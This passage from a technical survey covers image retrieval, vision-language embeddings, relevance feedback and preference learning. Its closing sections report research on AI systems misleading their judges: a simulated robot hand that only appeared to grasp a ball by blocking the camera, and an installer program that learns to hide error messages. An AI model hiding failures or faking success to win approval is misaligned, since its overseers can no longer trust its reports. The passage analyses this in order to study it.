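| Embed-RL-4B (2026) | 63.7 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 91.4 | 71.2 |
| WeMM-Embedding-9B (2026) | 76.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 95.6 | 81.9 |

The overall score has more than doubled, but this overstates the progress in retrieval. The question-answering score rose by 73 points and the retrieval score by 29. The comparison is also uneven. *Think Then Embed* (2025) notes that older models such as CLIP are tested without training on the benchmark's own data, while the newer models in its comparison train on MMEB data. But on the 16 data sets held back from that training, Embed-RL-4B scores 67.3 against CLIP's 38.7, so familiarity with the data can't explain most of the gain.

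Progress was still fast in 2026. The second version of MMEB adds video and scanned documents and has 78 data sets in all. *Think Then Embed* reported the highest score, 71.5, in October 2025. By August 2026 the largest WeMM model had reached 80.6.

CLIP compares a picture with a text, whereas the newer models are built on large language models and turn a sequence of pictures and words into a single embedding, so a query can be a picture plus an instruction. The set designer could submit Achen's painting with the words "rooms furnished like this" and the magazine editor could add "people lost in thought" instead, and the system could return different lists. In the Tencent trial, removing the instructions for each task lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. A benchmark with one fixed right answer per query probably understates the value of instructions, since they matter most when a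 query could have several right answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested plain searches by sentence. Their largest model ranked the right picture first for 64.6% of captions from the COCO collection, 87.8% from Flickr30k and 96.7% from DOCCI. The COCO figure may be low mainly because its captions are short and can fit several pictures in the collection, but only the picture the caption was written for counts as right. DOCCI's descriptions are long and detailed, so fewer pictures fit.

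Outside the benchmarks, they report gains in all 14 live trials in WeChat's recommendation systems, including better content matching and user engagement. These are the company's own results. Engagement is a proxy as well, since people also linger on things they weren't looking for.

### Which word goes with which thing

A request for images of police chasing students contains the same words as one for images of students chasing police. To answer both correctly, a system has to represent who is doing what to whom. Hare and colleagues located much of the semantic gap in relationships like these.

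Three tests directly examine whether a model tracks how the words in a caption fit together. Winoground pairs two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. ARO and SugarCrepe offer a true caption alongside a slightly altered false one, for example with two attributes swapped. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reports that strong CLIP-type models score near chance on ARO and Winoground when a caption changes which attribute belongs to which object. Within SugarCrepe, they do worst on swaps. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023), which introduced ARO, reports that models could do well on standard caption retrieval while largely ignoring word order.

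Lo attributes this to how little the contrastive loss changes when a model gets the pairing right. Suppose each training example sets the true caption against one wrong caption, which has probability $\pi$ of being a swap, such as "a blue car and a red dog" for an image of a red car and a blue dog. A model that ignores pairing gives both captions in a swap the same score, so its loss on that example is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. On all other examples it can do almost as well as a model that gets the pairing right. Ignoring the pairing therefore raises the average loss by at most about $0.69\,\pi$, plus small terms. If one wrong caption in 100,000 is a swap, that increase is about 0.000007. A perfect optimiser would still learn the pairing, but real training can easily stop before making such a small improvement.

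Lo proves that embeddings can distinguish two captions that differ only by swapped words, and measures how far apart the text networks of 18 released models place such captions. The distance was 25 to 35% of the maximum possible given how close each caption's embedding lies to that of a plain list of the same words. NegCLIP, whose developers trained it on swapped captions, had the highest value. These results support the view that the training data and the loss cause the weak separation, and that training on more swaps would fix it.

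Zhou and colleagues similarly used language models in the second stage of training to write plausible but incorrect captions as wrong answers. Their benchmark averages don't separate out swaps, so they don't show how much this helped. Lo's measurements don't show this either, because they cover only CLIP-type models.

Swaps in training may not be enough for nested descriptions, such as a man holding the lead of a dog that is carrying a red ball. Lo analyses encoders that build the embedding of a phrase by repeatedly averaging the embeddings of its parts. With two parts at each level, every further level halves a swap's effect on the final embedding. In Lo's simulations with 512 numbers per embedding, the same size as CLIP's, a swap remained detectable down to two levels. The limit applies only to encoders that build embeddings this way, and the proof for embeddings of finite size relies on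 an estimate that Lo does not prove.

### Fitting embeddings to human judgements

Captions show only indirectly which pictures people consider alike, and some researchers have asked people directly. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (*DreamSim*, 2023) showed people a generated picture and two variations of it, and asked which variation was closer to the original. They then adjusted existing embeddings, including CLIP's, to match people's choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025) started from people's judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. They fitted a model to these judgements, used it to predict judgements for many more pictures, and trained other networks on those predictions. Both groups report that their embeddings agree better with people's judgements.

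This corrects features that give too much weight to colour or too little to category. It can't account for the user's purpose, because the odd one out among a sunset, an orange and a lemon depends on whether the user is sorting by colour or by kind. Fu and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which their judges were unanimous. That gives cleaner training data but leaves out cases where two people want different things from the same picture, much as Barz and Denzler's choice of queries did.

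### One vector for everything

All of these systems compress each item into one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a list of fixed length can't produce every possible set of top results if relevant items must outscore the rest by a clear margin. Their theorem also holds for pictures, but they tested it only on text.

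Suppose that a collection has $n$ documents and that, for every group of $k$ of them, some query should return exactly that group. Suppose also that each relevant document has to outscore each irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$. Two queries that return different groups must disagree about the order of at least two documents, and by that margin. It follows that their embeddings lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. All embeddings have length one, and only so many points fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions at that spacing. Counting them gives

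$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 52 dimensions to be able to return every possible top 10, 425 for every top 100 and 3,296 for every top 1,000. Weller and colleagues say that most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and that the largest in research have around 4,096. The bound therefore rules out very little for someone who wants ten pictures. It could matter for a request that selects a large part of a collection, such as every Grand Prix photograph without a crash.

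To test this in practice, they built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents are correct for each query. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The table gives recall, which is the percentage of correct documents found in the first 100 results for the full version and the first 20 for the small one.

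| System | Full version, first 100 | Small version, first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector, 4,096 dimensions) | 18.9 | 97.7 |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector, 3,072 dimensions) | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector, 4,096 dimensions) | 4.8 | 73.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 54.8 | 99.1 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 93.6 | 100.0 |

The single-vector systems do very badly, even though the questions are easy to answer by reading the lists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, got every answer right when it read all 46 documents and all the queries together. Keyword matching doesn't solve the problem in general, because it depends on the query and document using the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90%.

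The theorem doesn't explain these failures, however. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and they concede that the models must have other weaknesses. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that $2k+1$ dimensions, or five for pairs, always suffice if no margin is required, though the margins can then be far too small to survive any noise. But the number of dimensions needed for the largest margin possible in any number of dimensions grows only in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$, so a collection can become very large before short lists are a problem.

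Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, examined another possible obstacle, the difficulty of learning to turn a query into a suitable vector. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the correct documents to compute a query vector that ranks those documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 text data sets, including LIMIT, these vectors reached a recall of at least 95%. Vectors that trained models produced from the query's text rarely exceeded 50%. After extra training on LIMIT, one model answered all the training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8% on new ones. A model with many vectors per document reached 99.8%.

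This points to learning rather than embedding size as the problem, but two things weaken the result. On the hardest group of data sets, the models had only 53 to 135 training queries each, so poor performance on new queries is expected. The 95% is also little evidence that the vectors capture meaning. If Bangachev and colleagues are right, well-spread vectors ensure that almost any small group of documents has a query vector that picks it out, even when the documents have nothing in common. That vector doesn't help a user if the system doesn't produce it from the user's words.

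Wikum and colleagues also prove that the correct rule can be hard to find even when a small network could represent it. In their construction, which they admit is contrived, a hidden intent determines which documents each combination of keywords should return, and changing one keyword can change the results completely. If a learner has access only to averages over the training data, as is roughly true of many gradient-based methods, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of keywords. A learner that can examine individual examples recovers the intent quickly, from about twice as many examples as there are keywords.

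## How far has feedback from users closed the gap?

Feedback gives a system some information about what the user wants, but the system can use it only through the features it already has. In trials with real people, feedback worked best when users judged pictures by something the system could measure. Many published tests used simulated users, so it is hard to say how much of the gap feedback closes in practice.

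### Learning which features matter

Researchers developed relevance feedback for text search in the 1960s and brought it to pictures in the 1990s. Zhou and Huang (2003), in *Relevance feedback in image retrieval*, give two reasons why it suits pictures. Pictures are more ambiguous than words, so the system needs more help. A person can also judge a picture almost instantly, while a document takes time.

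Some early image systems asked users to set the weights themselves, for example by deciding how much colour should count against texture. Few people know enough about the features to do this. In the version that Rui, Huang and colleagues, in *Relevance Feedback* (1998), proposed, the user only grades the results, and the system works out the weights:

1. The system ranks the collection by overall similarity to the query, with equal weights at first, and shows the top results.
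2. The user grades each result as highly relevant, relevant, no opinion, non-relevant or highly non-relevant. Each grade has a score, which is positive for relevant pictures and negative for non-relevant ones.
3. The system ranks the collection again by each feature alone. A feature's raw weight is the sum of the scores of the graded pictures near the top of its own ranking. Pictures that the user hasn't seen count as zero.
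4. The system replaces negative sums with zero, scales the weights so that they add up to one, and searches again.

Suppose someone has a photograph of a brown clay jug and wants vessels of the same shape. The system shows five pictures, and the user gives the top grade to a jug (A), the next to a slightly wider jug (B), no opinion to a bowl (C), non-relevant to a brown mask (D) and highly non-relevant to a brown blanket (E). Let these grades be worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. (The pictures and scores are invented, and Rui and colleagues call their own choice of scores arbitrary.)

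| Feature | Graded pictures in its own top five | Sum of scores | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | A, D, E | −1 | 0 |
| Texture | A, C, D | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shape | A, B, C | 3 | 0.75 |

The new weights change the ranking of two pictures that the user hasn't seen. A brown basket's similarity to the query is 0.9 in colour, 0.4 in texture and 0.3 in shape, and a black jug's is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the basket ranks higher, with a score of 0.53 to the jug's 0.50. With the new weights, the jug ranks higher, with 0.73 to the basket's 0.33, although the user never mentioned shape.

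The system also adjusts the weights of the numbers within each feature. If the relevant pictures all have nearly the same value for one of these numbers, that number is probably a good guide to what the user wants. The system therefore weights each number by the inverse of its standard deviation among the relevant pictures.

These feedback methods only reweight features that the designers supplied. Rui and colleagues explicitly assume that low-level features can capture high-level concepts. If a user wanted jugs that people used at weddings, no set of weights would pick them out unless those jugs happened to look alike.

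### What the test measured

The main experiment did not examine that assumption. For each query, Rui and colleagues chose a set of weights, ran the system with them and treated the resulting list as ideal. A person marked how relevant the pictures on that list were. The researchers then reset the weights to be equal, and a computer played the user, grading each new set of results according to the marks on the ideal list. After each round they computed a convergence ratio,

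$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{relevant pictures found}}{\text{relevant pictures in the ideal list}} \times 100\%,$$

in which highly relevant pictures counted for more than relevant ones.

In tests on both a museum collection of African and Peruvian artefacts and a much larger collection of stock photographs, the ratio rose most after the first round of feedback and only slightly after that. This matters because few users will grade results for long.

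But the system had produced the ideal list itself, so some set of weights could always bring the ratio to 100%. Without shape features, the ideal list would have reflected only colour and texture, and the ratio could still have reached 100%. If a picture suited the user but the chosen weights didn't retrieve it, it never entered the ideal list, so missing it did not lower the ratio. The experiment measured how fast feedback recovers a set of weights, under the untested assumption that the features could express what users meant.

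In a separate trial, users from computer vision, art, library science and industry compared the feedback system with one that had fixed weights, and all of them rated the feedback system much higher at capturing what they wanted. This is better evidence about the semantic gap because the users applied their own standards. The trial shows that feedback narrowed the gap, but it didn't measure how much of the gap remained.

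In one example, the query was a photograph of a glacier, and the first results included several buildings. After the user marked pictures of ice and water as relevant, the system returned many more such pictures. It used only colour and texture, which presumably worked because scenes of ice and water resemble each other in both.

### Searching for one picture

In *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System*, Cox, Miller and colleagues (1996) asked real users to find one particular photograph and counted how many screens of pictures they had to look at first. They did this partly because researchers often scored systems only by precision. Precision doesn't count the relevant pictures a system fails to show, which users can't recover, though they can skip irrelevant ones.

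PicHunter takes no query. It displays four pictures, the user clicks on any that resemble the target, and it displays four more. Instead of refining a query, it keeps a probability for every picture in the collection that this picture is the target. After a series of displays $D_1, \dots, D_k$ and user actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(T=i \mid a_1,\dots,a_k) \;\propto\; P(T=i)\prod_{m=1}^{k} P(a_m \mid T=i, D_m),$$

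where $T$ is the target. The last factor is a model of the user. It gives the probability that someone looking for picture $i$ would respond to the display in this way. The formula treats each action as independent of the earlier ones, which Cox and colleagues admit may be false.

Suppose four candidates remain, each with probability 1/4. Suppose also that each display shows two pictures and that users click the one nearer to their target 80% of the time. The user clicks the left-hand picture. Candidates A and B are nearer to that picture than to the other, so the system multiplies their probabilities by 0.8 and those of C and D by 0.2. After rescaling, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If the user next clicks the picture nearer to A and C, the probabilities become 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. A mistaken click would lower the target's probability without removing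 it from the search.

The real user model relied on 18 simple features, most of them the percentages of pixels in ranges such as red, grey or brown. A displayed picture scored highly for a candidate if it was closer to that candidate than the other displayed pictures were, judged on the features that best predicted people's choices. An S-shaped curve turned this score into the probability of a click. Cox and colleagues had checked the relationship on three people. The three people differed mainly in how often they clicked nothing, and were very similar when they did choose a picture. This gives some support to using one model for everybody, at least when the target is visible.

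The collection for the main test had 4,522 stock photographs, and the target stayed on the screen during the search.

| User | Searches | Targets found | Median displays per search | Mean displays when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of PicHunter's designers | 20 | 20 | 22 | 53 |
| A programmer from outside the project | 24 | 19 | 65 | 57 |
| Eight secretaries | 11 | 6 | 234 | 75 |

Cox and colleagues report an average of 55 displays, more than ten times better than chance. That average covers only the successful searches of the first two users, so it leaves out the programmer's five failures and all the secretaries' searches.

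Even the designer's searches took far more rounds than the clicks required in theory. In each round, a user can select any combination of the four pictures shown, including none, which makes 16 possible answers. If every answer were equally likely and free of error, three rounds could distinguish $16^3 = 4{,}096$ pictures, and a fourth would more than cover the collection. The designer's median was 22 rounds. The clicks conveyed much less information than they could have, probably because resemblance to four arbitrary photographs is a vague criterion and the features matched people's judgements only loosely.

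One secretary looking for a flamingo chose pictures with curves like that of its neck, but the search failed because none of the 18 features measured curvature. Her feedback was accurate and consistent, but the system couldn't use it, just as the system in the earlier example, which measured only colour, couldn't use the knowledge that users want a theme. The designer knew what the features measured and could choose pictures accordingly, so part of his success probably came from adapting to the system.

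PicHunter sometimes seemed to recognise subjects. After one click on an aircraft in the sky, it showed only aircraft in the sky for the next three rounds, although the collection also had visually similar photographs of eagles. Cox and colleagues call this overlearning. Someone looking for an eagle would probably have made the same clicks and then had to go through a long series of aircraft. For someone who wanted any picture of an aircraft, this would count as success. Cox and colleagues expected a system that was good at finding one target to be good at finding categories too, but this example suggests that the two aims can conflict.

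### Choosing what to ask

The 1996 version of PicHunter always displayed the pictures most likely to be the target. These are often nearly alike, so the user's choice between them reveals little. Suppose 40 pictures of aircraft and 40 of eagles remain, and each aircraft is slightly more likely to be the target than each eagle. The two most likely pictures would then both be aircraft. If neither is the target and the user can't say which is nearer to it, the response rules out only those two, and 78 candidates remain. If the system instead displays one aircraft and one eagle, a correct click leaves 39 candidates. The chance of displaying the target is almost the same in both cases.

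The later version, which Cox, Miller and colleagues (2000), in *The Bayesian image retrieval system, PicHunter*, describe, chooses displays by this kind of reasoning. Its measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that picture $i$ is the target. The system looks for the display that should leave the lowest entropy on average after the user responds. In the example, the entropy starts at about 6.3 bits. It stays there if the display has two aircraft and falls to 5.3 if it has one of each. Displaying the target itself brings the entropy to zero, so the same calculation also favours pictures that are likely to be right. Papathomas, Cox and colleagues, in *Psychophysical experiments on the PicHunter image retrieval system*, give the purpose of this scheme as better convergence, which means reaching the target in fewer rounds.

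Another method searches for a category instead of one target. It trains a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the pictures the user marked relevant and those marked irrelevant. The system then selects the pictures closest to the boundary, where its predictions are least certain, for the user to label. Finally, it returns the pictures farthest from the boundary on the relevant side.

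Zhou and Huang point out that such methods need a cooperative user. The most informative pictures are usually not the best results so far, so the user has to accept worse pictures for a few rounds to get a better list later. Most early systems were designed for impatient users and always displayed the best results they had. Zhou and Huang also note that asking for 40 marks at once is less efficient than asking for 20, updating the system, and using the answers to choose the next 20.

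### Too few marks

A system gets few answers from users, however well it chooses its questions. According to Zhou and Huang, users typically mark fewer than 20 pictures per round, while the features have dozens or hundreds of dimensions. Finding one weight for each of 100 features is already hard with 20 marks. A method that also allows for correlations between those features has to estimate a covariance matrix with 5,050 distinct entries.

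A small example from Zhou and Huang shows what goes wrong. Take two features and two relevant pictures, at the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pictures the user marked differ along one diagonal and agree exactly along the other. The direction of agreement should therefore get a high weight, but the formula weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, and the variance in that direction is zero. One published method gave such directions a weight of zero. Zhou and Huang object that the user's marks are evidence for the opposite.

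Their own remedy pulls the matrix towards one that weights all directions equally. Adding 0.01 to each entry on the diagonal of $C$ gives the direction of agreement a weight of 100 and the other direction a weight of about 1. This is a sensible repair, but the weight of 100 comes from the 0.01, and adding 0.1 would have given a weight of 10. The designer's choice therefore determined how much weight to give the direction that the user's marks picked out. With so few marks, much of what the system treats as relevant must depend on the designer's assumptions.

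Pictures that users mark as irrelevant are also difficult to learn from, because pictures can be irrelevant in many ways, whereas relevant ones tend to have something in common. Someone looking for horses may reject a car, a beach and a bowl of fruit, but the system can infer little about the rest of the collection from these three. Many standard learning methods treat relevant and irrelevant examples as equally representative, so they can draw the wrong boundary between them. One group added random pictures from the collection as extra negative examples, at the risk of including some relevant ones.

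Users are also inconsistent. They often disagree with the system's distance measure about which of two pictures is closer to a third. Zhou and Huang therefore recommend treating feedback as probabilistic, as PicHunter does.

A system could collect far more marks by pooling them across users. It might find, for example, that nearly everyone cares more about colour than texture, and start with better weights. But pooling works only for preferences that people share. A picture of a white horse may lie closer to a white sheep than to a brown horse until a user's marks show that colour doesn't matter in this search. Colour may matter again in the next search. Zhou and Huang describe a trade-off between storing common knowledge and leaving room for individual users. Pooling suits medical collections, where the useful categories vary little between users.

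Zhou and Huang credit relevance feedback with dramatic improvements in retrieval. But they judge that the semantic gap is often so wide that keywords, where a collection has them, are key to getting meaningful results.

### Feedback on modern embeddings

Systems such as CLIP compare pictures directly with text, so a user can type "flamingo" and will probably see one at once. Feedback is now needed to convey what the words leave out and to correct errors in how the system matches words to pictures.

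The older methods carry over easily because they work on any list of numbers. Scotti, Vadicamo and colleagues, in *A Comparative Demonstration of Relevance Feedback Methods for Image Retrieval*, show several of them side by side. The simplest is Rocchio's, which comes from text search. If $q$ is the embedding of the query, $\bar{x}^{+}$ the average embedding of the pictures marked relevant and $\bar{x}^{-}$ the average of those marked irrelevant, the new query is

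$$q' = \alpha q + \beta \bar{x}^{+} - \gamma \bar{x}^{-},$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. Vadicamo and Scotti (2025), in *Comparative analysis of relevance feedback techniques for image retrieval*, compared this with a support vector machine, PicHunter and a fourth method called polyadic search. They found that negative examples improved results significantly. For searches with many right answers, the support vector machine and a version of PicHunter that takes negative feedback did best, especially over several rounds.

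Khaertdinov, Popa and Tintarev (2025), in *A Little More Like This*, measured how much feedback adds to two versions of CLIP and two other models of its kind. They used captions from Flickr30k and COCO as queries and compared four sources of feedback:

- Pseudo-relevance feedback treats the top results as relevant without asking anyone.
- Generative feedback uses captions that a language model wrote for the top results.
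- A small additional network combines details from the top pictures and their generated captions.
- Simulated explicit feedback uses captions that people had written for the pictures, as an estimate of the best that real feedback could do.

Their measure scores a search 1 if the right picture comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 if it comes lower. The last three sources improved this score by 3 to 5% for smaller models and by 1 to 3% for larger ones. Pseudo-relevance feedback did less well. The sunset example shows its weakness. The top result was an orange on a table, and if the system treats it as relevant, it moves the query towards fruit.

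No person marked a picture in any of these tests, and the first three sources contain nothing about the user beyond the original query. They can reduce errors from poor matching by helping a system use the query better, but they can't supply intent that the query leaves out. The smaller gains for larger models are weak evidence that better models make feedback unnecessary, because each query was a caption for one picture and only that picture counted as correct. The test therefore didn't cover users who type the same words but want different pictures, which is where feedback should help most.

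*Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search* (Ma and Ngo, 2025) updates PicHunter for finding one video in a large collection. Ma and Ngo argue that embeddings make it harder for users to give consistent feedback, because people can see roughly what makes two pictures close in colour but not what makes two embeddings close. Their system simplifies the task by showing users pairs of videos and having them pick the one closer to the target. Choosing the best four out of eight videos can take 22 comparisons, while judging the same eight in pairs takes four.

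The system also keeps several embeddings and assumes that a user's judgement will agree with only some of them. For each answer, a trained model predicts which embeddings agree with the user, and only those affect the probabilities. Feedback brought the target to first place in over 60% of searches when it started between ranks 10 and 50, and in over 40% when it started between ranks 1,000 and 5,000.

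These are large improvements, but a program simulated the user. It was given the target, measured which video was closer to it in each of the system's embeddings, and chose the one that was closer in most of them. This is more realistic than the perfect user in PicHunter's simulations, because the choice sometimes conflicts with some of the embeddings. But it always matches at least half of them. A person who judges by the curve of a flamingo's neck may choose a video that none of the embeddings favor, and the simulation leaves that case out. As in the test by Rui and colleagues, the right answer was defined by the system's own features.

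### Saying more than yes or no

When a user marks a picture, the mark doesn't show why they chose it. In 1996 Cox and colleagues suggested adding separate buttons for colour and texture, and letting users outline the part of a picture that mattered. Later researchers developed several ways for users to explain their marks in more detail.

WhittleSearch uses relative attributes, which let the user compare a result with the target on a named quality, such as "more formal than these shoes". Suppose a collection has 1,000 pairs of shoes and the pair on the screen is in the middle of the range from casual to formal. "Not relevant" rules out that pair and perhaps a few like it, but "more formal" rules out half of the collection. Ten answers that each halved what was left would reduce 1,000 pairs to one. Real answers overlap, since formal shoes also tend to be less colourful, so progress would be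 slower. The method also needs features that can rank shoes by formality much as the user would, so it still faces the semantic gap.

PinView asked less effort of users by using eye movements along with clicks. A user looks at many more pictures than they would mark, so eye movements could ease the shortage of examples. They are a noisier signal, though, because people also look at things that are merely odd. Clicks have a similar weakness as evidence of what people value.

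In composed retrieval, the query is a picture and a change described in words, such as a photograph of a chair and "in green leather". This suits many cases where a picture alone is ambiguous, but the text specifies only what to change, not what to keep. One user may want the same chair in green leather, while another may want any green leather chair from the same decade.

Dialogue lets the system ask about such things. Khaertdinov and colleagues describe several recent designs. In one from 2024, a language model asks the user clarifying questions and takes the earlier conversation into account. In another 2024 design, a language model scores pictures according to how the user interacted with parts of them. A 2025 system called VISA refines descriptions of the candidates through question answering and uses them to reorder the results. *Interactive Image Retrieval Meets Query Rewriting* (2025)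 uses language models to rewrite the query.

Choosing a good question in a dialogue is the same problem as choosing a good display in PicHunter. "Is it a photograph?" is useless if every remaining candidate is one, and "Is there a dog in it?" is most useful if about half of them have dogs. Unlike a display, a question can concern anything the user can describe, including the purpose of the search, without the system first having to find pictures that illustrate it.

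How much a dialogue helps still depends on how the system uses the answers. Ma and Ngo discuss a 2021 system that asked users about objects in the target and then filtered and reordered the candidates. They report that it could not help when the target started far down the ranking. For example, a set designer might accurately describe the interior she wants, but if the system reorders only its first 100 results, her answer cannot bring up the right painting from rank 1,000.

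## What can feedback not reveal about what people want?

Even unlimited feedback identifies what people want only in combination with assumptions about how they judge. Retrieval systems usually get too few marks from users, but even with as many as it needed, a system might not learn how strongly people feel, what they would have thought if they had seen everything, or whether they chose something by mistake. A different kind of data can sometimes supply the missing information, but in other cases the system has to rely on an assumption.

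### What comparisons identify

A preference comparison is a person's judgement that one of two outputs is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons of short clips to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Non-expert judges gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

Engineers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output $a$ a value $u(a)$ and assumes that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

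$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

If the values are equal, the choice is a coin toss. If $a$ is worth 1 more than $b$, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, 88% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln \frac{P(a \succ b)}{1 - P(a \succ b)} = u(a) - u(b).$$

Unlimited comparisons reveal how likely judges are to prefer each output in every pair. If the model is right and the judges see everything, these probabilities determine every difference in value. Only a constant added to all the values remains unknown, and it never changes which output is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this result for sequences of actions.

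The model estimates the strength of a preference from how inconsistently people choose. If a person always picked the better output, however small its advantage, the comparisons would show the order of the outputs but not how much better one is than another. The estimated values are therefore accurate only if people are inconsistent in the way the formula assumes.

Engineers can test part of this assumption. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under the model they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. A figure of 60% would show that the model is wrong. With only two outputs, any percentage fits the model, so this test isn't possible.

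### People who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data the model receives. This could include who the judge was, what the judge was trying to do, or the day of the week.

Suppose that two groups of judges compare outputs A and B, and that each judge always picks the output they value more.

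| Output | Value to 60% of judges | Value to 40% of judges | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher, by about 0.4. But B's average value is higher by 3.4. If the 10 in the table were a 1, every comparison would come out the same, but B's average value would fall to 0.4 and A would be ahead. A method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every such method ranks outputs differently from their average values in some cases, even with unlimited data.

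One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Training the chatbot on users' comparisons of its answers makes it mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the few who need the money.

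Hidden context can pull the learned ranking away from the average values when a minority of people have a lot at stake in particular outputs. If it only adds the same kind of random noise to every output, the ranking normally still matches those averages, so judges who are equally careless about everything do little harm.

With more than two outputs, the result also depends on what else the judges see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs come up equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average share of wins against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. If we add an output C to the example, and the majority ranks the three A, B, C while the minority ranks them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. B now gets the highest score, even though nobody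 has changed their mind about A or B and nobody ranks C first.

### Ratings, names and averages

Numerical ratings would fix the problem in the example with two outputs. If judges report how much they value each output, fitting a model to their ratings by least squares gives the averages, 0.6 and 4. This assumes that the judges share a scale, so that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1.

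Recording who made each comparison would separate the two groups, but it wouldn't reveal the minority's preference strength of 10 if everyone always picks what they value more. The records could reveal that strength if each judge's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. The majority would then pick A 73% of the time, the minority would pick B 99.995% of the time, and A would win 44% of all comparisons. Even then, a person with mild preferences who chooses consistently would look the same as a person who cares a lot.

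Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of values to each output instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for chatbots, half about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% for the two combined. The drop shows that the combined data lacks something relevant.

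Judging each answer by the low end of its range makes the scores more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the cautious version of the other method. The cautious version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The method can detect disagreement and score answers cautiously where it finds it, but it can't determine whether the minority's value for B is 10 or 1, because the same comparisons fit both.

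Even if the true values were known, a majority vote would still choose A, although B is better on average because the minority cares so much more. Choosing between majority voting and averaging is a moral decision about whose preferences should count and how much. Averaging would help the students who need grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Judges also have reasons to be dishonest, since they can gain by misreporting a ranking under the Borda count or exaggerating a rating under averaging.

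A system can sometimes avoid choosing between people who want different things. A search engine can return different lists to the set designer and the magazine editor, and a chatbot can ask a student about family income before it answers. But a system that uses a single score for everyone has to choose.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In 2017 Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The judges watched through one camera, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The judges gave honest feedback about the picture they saw. This is the sensory gap again, but here it misled the people giving the feedback.

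Lang and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically. Their judge sees an observation $o$, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which sequence of events $s$ produced it. If $G(s)$ is the true value of those events, the judge acts as though the value were

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

which is the average over everything that might have happened. Standard training assumes that the judge saw the events themselves, so it rewards whatever raises this average.

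One of their examples is a program that installs software and can hide its error messages. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the installation succeeds half of the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A successful installation always leaves a message in the log. If the log is blank, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the program hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try, so the judge values a blank log at −1.2.

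| What the program does | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on the judge's feedback teaches the program to hide its errors unless the judge believes the chance that a blank log conceals a failure is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues ran their version with a simulated judge, and the program's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

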